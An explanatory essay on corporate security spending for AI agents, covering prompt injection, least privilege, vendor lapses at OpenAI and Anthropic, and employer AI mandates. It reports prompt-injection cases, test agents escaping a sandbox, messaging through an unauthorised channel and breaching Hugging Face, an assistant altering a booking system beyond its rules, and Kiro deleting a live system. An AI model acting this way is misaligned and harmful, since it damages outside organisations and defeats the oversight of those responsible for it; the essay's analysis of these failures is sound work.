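# Do companies under-invest in securing AI agents? Vendors, employers that require AI use, and the evidence on security spending

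## What securing an AI agent involves, and what under-investment means

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as running code or sending email, through tools and accounts that a company gives it. Its security depends on the vendors that develop and sell the models and agents, and on the deploying firms that use them on their own systems and data. Some deploying firms also require their staff to use AI. Critics say that both groups spend too little on security. The dispute is partly about facts, such as budgets and breaches, and partly about what "too little" means, since the phrase covers at least three different complaints.

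### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. That person can stop wrong or malicious text from affecting the company's systems. An agent carries out most of the steps without a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as typically a language model connected to outside tools, data sources, a memory and a planning process, with permission to act on other systems. The user may state the goal only loosely, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of the job.

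The security risk of an AI agent comes from a combination of traits: it reads text written by outsiders, holds credentials to company systems, and acts without a person approving each step. Companies have used software with each of these traits separately for decades. A spam filter reads strangers' mail, and a backup script runs unattended with powerful credentials, but nobody can give either of them a new task by sending it a message.

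OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, illustrates the difference with invoice processing that depends on a document-signing service. Suppose the subscription to that service is about to lapse. An employee would see that renewing it means signing a new contract and would ask a manager. Conventional payment software would stop because no rule covers the case. An agent might treat the renewal as part of keeping invoices moving and pay for it. If the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every technical check even though nobody at the company agreed to the contract.

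Firms are handing over this kind of authority quickly. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 people responsible for IT and security decisions. Seven in ten said they now allow AI to decide and act in cases where, a year before, a person would have had to approve.

### One assistant with three kinds of access

A software company might give its account managers an assistant that can read and send email, look up the customer database, and read and change the code repository, which holds the source code of the company's product. When a customer writes in about a bug, the assistant can check the contract, find the fault, draft a fix and reply. This kind of access is not unusual. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, drawing on a 2026 report by the networking company Cisco, describes assistants connected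 to ticketing systems, code repositories, chat platforms and internal databases.

The best-known danger is prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. David C explains that a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

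If the hostile text arrives in a customer's email, the assistant could use its mailbox access to send messages in the company's name. It could also fetch other customers' records from the database and put them in its reply. In the repository, it could add an unapproved outside component to the product or switch off a security test. OpenAI works through the repository case for coding agents. Help Net Security describes a similar incident in which a malicious bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub carried hidden instructions, and an agent that read the report leaked data from private repositories.

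Much of the risk comes from combining permissions. An assistant that can both read the customer database and send email can leak customer data, while one with only one of those permissions is of little use to a thief. David C suggests estimating the risk by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Requiring a person to approve outgoing messages helps only partly. As OpenAI points out, the agent may already have read the sensitive data, which may still leave by some other permitted route.

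An agent can do harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that a user asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The account managers' assistant could make a similar mistake on a larger scale, such as merging the records of two different customers while removing duplicates.

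A harmless assistant differs from a dangerous one in its authority exposure, the term Choi (2026) uses in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* for how much data, how many systems and how much power to act an agent has. The standard way to limit it is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. To answer a billing question, an assistant needs one customer's record for a few minutes, not the whole database all year. To fix a bug, it needs only to propose a change to the code, which a person or a separate check can approve or reject.

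### What the money buys, and who controls it

Spending on agent security goes on six main things. OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate both discuss how vendors and deploying firms share the work, and the division comes out roughly like this:

| What the money buys | The vendor's part | The deploying firm's part |
|---|---|---|
| Permission design | Builds the means to grant narrow, short-lived access; protects any credentials it stores | Chooses the data, tools and actions each agent gets, and when a person must approve |
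| Isolation | Keeps customers' agents and data apart on systems it hosts | Confines agents on its own machines and limits where data can go |
| Logging and monitoring | Makes the agent record its actions in a usable form | Collects the records, watches them and ties each action to a responsible person |
| Testing | Trains models to resist attack and attacks them before release | Tests the agent with its own data, tools and permissions |
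| Review staff | Check models, products and outside components before release | Check each deployment, and check again when an agent gains tools, data or autonomy |
| Incident response | Repairs the model or platform | Stops the agent, revokes its access and repairs the damage |

How the vendor and the firm divide security work depends on who hosts the agent. If the firm runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the credentials, the access controls and the machines, and the vendor supplies little more than the model. If the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor secures the service, but the firm still chooses who may use the agent, what it can reach and which actions need approval.

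The vendor and the firm deploying an agent cannot do each other's security work. The firm cannot retrain the vendor's model to resist injected instructions, and OpenAI concedes that parts of the supporting infrastructure may be opaque to the customer. The vendor cannot know that an account manager needs one record rather than fifty thousand.

OpenAI, which sells agents and so has an interest in how responsibility is divided, says in its guide that whoever deployed the agent is responsible for the outcome. The government agencies, which don't sell agents, spread the duties more widely. Their advice on design is chiefly for developers, and their advice on development is for developers and vendors. Their advice on deployment and day-to-day operation is for both vendors and operators, though a vendor might prefer to leave that work to the customer.

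Some of this work barely shows up as security spending. Choi distinguishes yearly spending on monitoring, detection and response, which makes a breach less likely, from a firm's inherited architecture of access controls and data separation, which determines how much damage a breach can do. A firm could double that spending without changing the architecture. Designing permissions also takes staff time and makes agents less convenient to use. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that firms put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio sells products that restrict access, so Nandakumara has a commercial reason to say this, but the incentive to delay is easy to believe because firms don't want to break a tool that has just become useful.

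### How a company sets its security budget

A company's chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for its security. The CISO typically compares the company's defences with a framework, which is a structured list of risks and controls, often from a standards body. The CISO then plans projects to close the gaps and asks senior management to fund them.

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs at large organisations, about how their firms manage security investment. The executives most often said that perceived risk reduction and compliance with regulations drove their spending. To choose between threats, they relied first on industry best practice and frameworks, then on past attacks against their own firm. Few calculated a return on investment, and one healthcare CISO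 called the idea a fallacy. The interviews are more than a decade old, and IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants, so they are better evidence of how firms set security budgets than of how much they spend today.

The process needs a statement of how much risk the company will accept, and often there isn't one. *Beyond the Firewall* (Learmount, 2026) draws on interviews with 23 security leaders, directors, regulators and others. CISOs described their companies' appetite for risk as "implicit, never written down". They also said they were present when the decisions were made but had no vote, and Learmount notes that they often lack formal authority over the budgets they depend on.

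Nandakumara, quoted by Zorz, says the business leader who approved a use of AI should be responsible for its outcome, while the CISO should be responsible for the limits: what the agent can access, what it may do, and how quickly someone can stop it. Under that split, a CISO could veto connecting the account managers' assistant to the customer database, or shut the assistant down after an incident, but could not cancel the project or decide how large a loss the company should be willing to risk. Deloitte also gives business leaders responsibility for risk thresholds.

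Even the narrower power can fail in practice. A security lead at a financial start-up complained to Learmount that the board preaches resilience but rewards speed to market. As a result, Learmount reports, project teams bypass security checks to hit launch dates. Many organisations have no CISO. In Deloitte's survey, 49% of organisations reported having the role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

### Three meanings of "under-invest"

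An example with invented figures helps distinguish the meanings of under-investment. Suppose a control costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach from 5% to 3%.

If a breach would cost the firm $6 million, the control saves it $120,000 a year on average. Skipping the control would be private under-investment, which means spending less on security than would serve the firm's own interest.

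Now suppose that the firm would lose only $3 million, while its customers would lose another $7 million. The control saves the firm $60,000 a year, which is less than its price, so the firm is better off without it. But the control saves the firm and its customers $200,000 a year together. Skipping it is social under-investment, which means spending less than would be best once losses to customers and other outsiders are counted. Economists call the customers' share an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it, and models such as Choi's treat it separately from the firm's own loss. Better information or management might cure private under-investment, but a firm that is already serving its own interest has no reason to change until a law, a contract or a customer gives it one.

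The remaining complaint is that a firm spends enough money, but too late or on the wrong things. It might buy a control only after its assistant has had full access to the customer database for a year, or buy a filter for suspicious emails and leave access to the database unrestricted. There are signs of both problems in the survey that Zorz reports. Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most also thought it more important to restrict AI's access than to foresee each possible attack. Yet when they named their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than picked any other option. These answers describe practices and include no dollar figures. The complaint is also older than AI agents. When Moore and colleagues asked executives whether their peers spent too little,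 too much or about the right amount, 29% volunteered that their peers were spending in the wrong areas, which was not one of the options.

Under any of these meanings, a breach alone does not prove that a firm under-invested. In the example, a firm that buys the control still faces a 3% chance of a breach every year, so about three in every hundred firms that chose correctly will suffer one each year. The executives in the 2015 interviews understood this and said they had to accept some risks rather than remove them.

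A clean record proves just as little, because the firm that skips the control has a 77% chance of avoiding a serious breach for five years, compared with 86% for the firm that buys it. A clean record can still influence the budget. Moore and colleagues found that the few executives who felt unsupported by senior management worked at firms with no recent security trouble, and that those firms saw no reason to go beyond what regulators required. A clean record is also meaningful only if the firm would have noticed a breach, and only 49% of the respondents in Zorz's report said that they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A better test of under-investment is whether the firm passed up a control that was worth its price, given what it could have known at the time.

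Critics of the vendors say that AI companies put releases ahead of security. Critics of employers say that firms impose AI mandates, which are rules or targets requiring staff to use AI tools, without paying to secure those tools. Defenders reply that spending is catching up and that money is not the main constraint. The two sides disagree about who bears the loss when an attacker compromises an agent, what budget figures show, whether security review keeps pace with delivery, and whether incident reports would reveal a shortfall if there were one.

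## The case that AI companies put releases ahead of security

A vendor earns money when it releases a model, while an extra month of security work before the release brings in no visible revenue and may let competitors release first. Critics say this pressure leads executives at AI companies to keep a release date when security work threatens to delay it. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because its employees have talked to reporters and partly because it has published a long account of its own worst incident.

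### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times reported the exchange on 29 September, and Business Standard reprinted the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards relies on the account of the employees, who spoke anonymously.

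The critics think these emails belong to a pattern. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a fuller version of the Times story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes months of staff complaints about how models were tested. Staff also asked whether the software OpenAI used for its daily security work had flaws. The two employees said the company either ignored such questions or acted on them too slowly. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its CISO, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If the employees are right, OpenAI's CISO had the kind of say in security decisions that CISOs elsewhere complain they lack.

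Outside researchers told the Times of a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with the help of a model made by Anthropic, a competitor. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the researchers reached OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours and stopped there without reading the source code. OpenAI at first objected to their methods, and Stuckey wrote in a shared chat channel that it was sad how far they had gone to prove their point. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

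In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report sat untouched in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he wrote to friends at the company and to Stuckey, who all answered promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious flaw.

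Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once on flaws that outsiders find. Pusateri also said that OpenAI recognised that it needed to move faster on security and had slowed some of its AI development. Wardle's account seems to conflict with the claim that OpenAI acts at once, at least for reports submitted through its standard process.

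In early November, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had taken these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main worry was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The employees argued that a foreign government could obtain this material fairly easily.

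Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, has made the critics' argument under their own name. DePue wrote on X that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from their country's greatest adversaries. This claim about the whole industry doesn't assume that anyone is careless, because an executive who takes the danger seriously may still conclude that falling behind is worse.

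Another OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in security. OpenAI also disputed part of the description. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not hold the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Two of the people who spoke to Reuters agreed that the company had begun to change course.

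Two cautions apply to all this testimony. Much of what the five people described concerns the theft of OpenAI's own secrets rather than whether its agents are safe for customers and outsiders. The two are connected, since broad access inside a company also helps a misbehaving agent, but a firm could handle one well and the other badly. Also, large companies receive internal warnings all the time, and reporters look for the ones that came true. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many warnings its executives heeded, or how many they dismissed without harm.

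The emails about monitoring are harder to set aside than the rest, because of what happened next.

### Seven weeks of signs before anyone stopped the tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the isolated environment that the company had built for them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, in a technical report and in a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two news accounts of the technical report fill in some dates: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Together they give this sequence:

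| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised channel through which agents leave one another messages. The team also sees agents reach the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to agents using the same channel and decide that the evaluation need not stop. |
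| 5 July | A day after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident. The security team repairs and rebuilds the service, and the tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI notices. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
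| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity. Staff begin to stop the test runs and investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents carried out the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it had been a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the decision to stop the runs.

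OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message channel or grasp what it meant, although another team had seen it in use about six weeks earlier. They therefore treated the incident as an outage and a security hole. They closed the hole, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new channel and were back on the internet.

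The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have that day. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking, and staff who stopped at every suspicious sign would never finish one. That is a reason to set the stopping rule before the test begins, rather than leave it to whoever is on call as a release date approaches. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

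OpenAI's most damaging admission is that it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag signs of misconduct. Before the incident, OpenAI was already running them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

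That estimate may slightly overstate what OpenAI's monitor would have caught in early July. It describes the monitoring OpenAI had in August, and the company says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. But even a weaker monitor would have had a lot to find. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, described about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, with some 700 of the agents joining the attack.

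OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards because it wanted to know what its models could do, and for some safeguards this makes sense. When the company later tested the models with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A test run that way would have measured the safeguards as much as the model. But the need for a realistic test does not explain why OpenAI left the monitor off, because a monitor that only reads and raises alerts lets the model do everything it would otherwise have done until a person steps in.

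OpenAI also points out that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. This is a fair defence for the first escape but a poor one for the second, in July, because by then one team had watched agents reach the internet and another had traced an alert to them.

Most of what the public knows about the missed signs comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their independent review did not cover the late-May sighting, the alert of 27 June or the decision to resume testing after 5 July. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its account. The admissions are probably true, because a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but they may be incomplete.

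The incident closely matched the two employees' warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during testing. A few months after that warning, a model under test did serious damage while the relevant monitor was off. It is unclear whether the measures the employees wanted would have covered these particular tests. But given the emails, OpenAI cannot argue that nobody at the company had thought of the problem.

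The problems continued after July. OpenAI disclosed in September, according to 凤凰网, that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had then found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in response. Its failure to find these gaps over the summer suggests that the problem was more than a single oversight.

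### Similar incidents at other companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, told the Times that this was in a sense OpenAI's own problem, because its security seemed so bad and its training practices so sloppy. He added that the other AI companies were not much better. The second remark matters more to the case against vendors in general, and some evidence for it appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

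On 23 July, two days after that disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching their records. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed the incidents, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time it published.

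The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

Anthropic stresses that its models used internet access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out, and that it found the incidents by looking for them. It classes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is reassuring about the models' values but arguably reflects worse on the company's care over security, because any company can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet, while none can check in advance for a flaw that nobody has discovered. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections carefully beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran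 would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found the incidents within about a day of starting to look. The records of the earliest had been available since the spring, so Anthropic could have begun finding incidents then if it had chosen to read them.

A later, much wider review by Anthropic found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found no other case as severe. This supports the view that one faulty arrangement was to blame, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic's models were responsible for widespread, undetected breakouts.

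According to Axios, Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and the Times counts Google among the companies with similar incidents. The developer Simon Willison called Anthropic's disclosure "something of a pattern" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), written the same day.

The pattern is real, but competition between vendors may not fully explain it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. They included attempts to set up fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. The institute ran into much the same trouble as the companies, even though it has no products to launch.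 Perhaps everyone who tests these models formed their habits on weaker ones and was slow to change them.

That explanation and the critics' can both be true. The institute's experience shows that people can make this mistake even when they have no release date to meet, but it doesn't account for an email in which executives cite the release date.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

The test incidents all happened in research settings. In October a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to try something closer to an ordinary attack. Cathedral said its agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Abdullahi (2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*), they got in through another company's software.

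Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal chat messages among the material the researchers reached. Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had shut off the access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's reward programme for outside researchers. Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards.

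Cathedral, like any security startup, gains from a dramatic result. It also has a tie to OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic's. On 2 November, about a week after the story broke, OpenAI announced a security drive that would include Cathedral's researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the intrusion, but Cathedral's interests are a reason to be wary of its account of how bad the intrusion was.

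The figures of under 12 hours at Anthropic and 72 hours for Hacktron at OpenAI mean little without a comparison, though both sound damning. If the same agents could enter a typical bank or hospital in six hours, Anthropic would be better defended than most, and its result would mainly show how strong attackers have become. Nobody seems to have run that comparison. One could argue that an AI company should be far better defended than a typical firm, given what it holds and that its staff knew before anyone else what such agents could do. Anthropic says its most valuable material stayed out of reach. Monitoring that detected an intruder within hours is also a clear improvement on test logs that nobody had read for three months.

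### From lapses to budgets

None of these reports and disclosures contains a security budget. Widmann said that OpenAI invests heavily but gave no amount. The only sums given are the $6,500 and $500 rewards and a $100 million request made after the breach. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide that amount in computing power for building defences. Delangue was asking for amends, so his figure does not show what OpenAI was spending in June.

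One anonymous source told Reuters that in August a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. This claim is the closest thing to a measure of effort. A shift that large might mean that security was badly understaffed before, or it might be what any company does in the month after an emergency. One can't tell which without knowing how many people were working on security in July.

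A firmer judgement is possible about the monitor that OpenAI left off, because deciding whether that one control was worth paying for doesn't require knowing the total budget. OpenAI had already paid to develop the monitor, so covering more tests would have cost only computing power and staff time. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI then had to put its largest planned training run on hold. Even if one ignores Hugging Face's losses and allows that a breach was far from certain beforehand, it is hard to believe that the monitor would have cost OpenAI more than it was worth. OpenAI therefore probably under-invested in this control, even judged only by its own interest.

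This doesn't show that OpenAI's security budget was too small. The monitor covered staff's coding agents but not models being tested for hacking ability, and a company with twice the money could have made the same choice. Anthropic likewise failed to check for an open internet connection, though checking would have cost very little.

Even if OpenAI published a security budget, the figure might not settle the critics' charge. When the two employees raised their concerns, the executives said that the tests had to move quickly, not that money was short. The critics say vendors refuse to delay releases for security, and a security budget would not normally record such delays.

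## The case that employers require AI use without paying to secure it

Employers that deploy agents also have to choose between speed and security, and critics say many chose speed when they required staff to use AI. They argue that when an employer requires AI use and measures it, staff run more agents and connect them to more accounts and data, because an agent that can reach only a few systems is of little use. They add that managers reward staff for using AI but not for leaving a permission switched off. If the employer sets no matching security target and gives the security team no extra money, the argument goes, the firm's authority exposure keeps growing while its ability to control that exposure stays the same.

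For example, an account manager who has to show weekly AI use has a reason to connect an assistant to the customer database, even if looking up a record by hand would take only a minute. The security team then has to check another connection without any extra staff.

There is good evidence about the mandates and the rewards. The claim about money rests mostly on people who sell security services.

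### What employers asked for

AI mandates were already common in 2025. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* cites a September survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required a certain number of employees to use AI tools. Amazon, Meta and Accenture are the best-documented cases, and each measured something different.

In November 2025, two senior vice presidents at Amazon, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed a memo that named Kiro, the company's own coding agent, as its recommended development tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Early in 2026 it began tracking how many tokens staff used, as The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports. Tokens are the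 pieces of text that a model reads or writes, each about three-quarters of a word, and heavy use is expensive. Officially, the counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them anyway.

Meta went further and changed its performance reviews. Its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff in a November 2025 memo that the company would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. According to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025), the memo made using AI to get results and build tools a "core expectation", but it would not count in the 2025 reviews. A Meta spokesperson later told IT Brew that the company judged the impact staff achieved with the tools, not how much they used them. About two dozen employees who lost their jobs in May 2026 dispute this and allege in a lawsuit that usage was associated with labels such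 as "AI Native". Meta denies the allegations and says it never used the labels to evaluate anyone.

In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that they would have to use its AI tools regularly to be considered for leadership roles. It was already tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins to tools including AI Refinery and SynOps, according to TechRepublic's *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption* (2026). HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions* reports that the policy did not apply to staff in 12 European countries.

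Published accounts of these mandates describe a measure of AI use but no comparable measure of security. That fits the critics' argument but doesn't prove it, because reporters have little reason to mention a firm's routine security targets.

### Tokenmaxxing

Some staff met AI usage targets by giving AI work that didn't need doing, a practice called tokenmaxxing. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, cites a May 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running an internal tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

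The choice of tool matters more for security than the wasted money, which got most of the attention. Amazon staff were using MeshClaw, which lets an employee create agents that can trigger code deployments, sort email and act in apps such as Slack. Under least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires, an agent doing a task that someone invented for a leaderboard would get no access.

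Much tokenmaxxing is probably harmless, though. An engineer worried about job security told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they asked an AI to look things up in documentation and to prototype features they never meant to build. This uses tokens but exposes no customer data. There seems to be no published case of a breach that began with a made-up task.

The volume of AI use still makes agents hard to supervise. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per worker, far more text than anyone could check.

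Several firms have since retreated:

- **Amazon** dropped its leaderboard, KiroRank, in May. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company said that a group of employees had built the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. By October, Amazon's guidance for engineers called usage metrics "deeply flawed", as Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports.
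- **Meta** lost its leaderboard in April, when the employee who had built it took it down. In September the company told staff that their reviews would no longer depend on how much they used AI, according to WIRED.
- **Accenture** asked staff to stop using AI for simple jobs such as emails and presentations, and the language-learning company **Duolingo** dropped AI usage as a performance measure. SHRM, an association for HR professionals, reported both changes in August.
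- **Uber** used up its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool by April. It then capped each employee at $1,500 of tokens a month, according to Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*.

The critics' claim that firms reward raw usage is therefore partly out of date, but most of these firms changed course because of cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) describes companies reacting to bills that rose without a matching rise in productivity. Firms see those bills every month, but an agent with too much access causes no visible loss until something goes wrong, so their quick response to rising bills is not evidence that they have dealt with excessive access.

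The retreat also weakens an earlier step in the critics' argument, because it suggests that agents spread with or without a mandate. Uber overspent because its engineers took up the tool faster than the company had forecast. Meta staff told WIRED that their token use was still surging after the change to reviews, because they were testing Hatch, an agent that browses the web and operates other applications. Meta encourages them to use Hatch but doesn't require it. Some have hesitated to connect it to their personal email and calendars, partly because it might mess up something important. Dropping the mandate let them hold back without fearing for their reviews, but it did not reduce total AI use.

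### Amazon's December outage

Amazon is the most instructive case because it had a mandate to use AI, an agent with real authority and an incident within a few weeks. Amazon disputes much of what reporters have written about the incident.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI tool had contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the coding tool, Kiro, change a system that customers use in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which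 AWS would normally require for such a change.

In its rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Presumably the engineer either approved the deletion or had set Kiro not to ask.

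Several employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in a second incident. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then said in its rebuttal that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Neither statement rules out an incident elsewhere in the company.

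Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system, but Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* calls this a technicality. A human engineer is unlikely to do something so drastic because they have judgement and fear being fired, and companies have long relied on that caution instead of enforcing it through permissions. An agent doesn't fear being fired, so on this view, a role that was safe enough for a careful engineer may be too broad for the same engineer working through an agent, and the company should narrow it.

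Nobody broke in to cause this outage, and there is no sign that anyone stole data, but it bears on security because the controls that failed also limit what an attacker can do. If an agent can delete a live system by mistake, an attacker who takes control of it through prompt injection can delete the system on purpose. Requiring a second person to approve the change would help in both cases. In defending the AI tool, Amazon said that a role had more access than anyone expected, and so conceded the most important point here, that it had failed to enforce least privilege.

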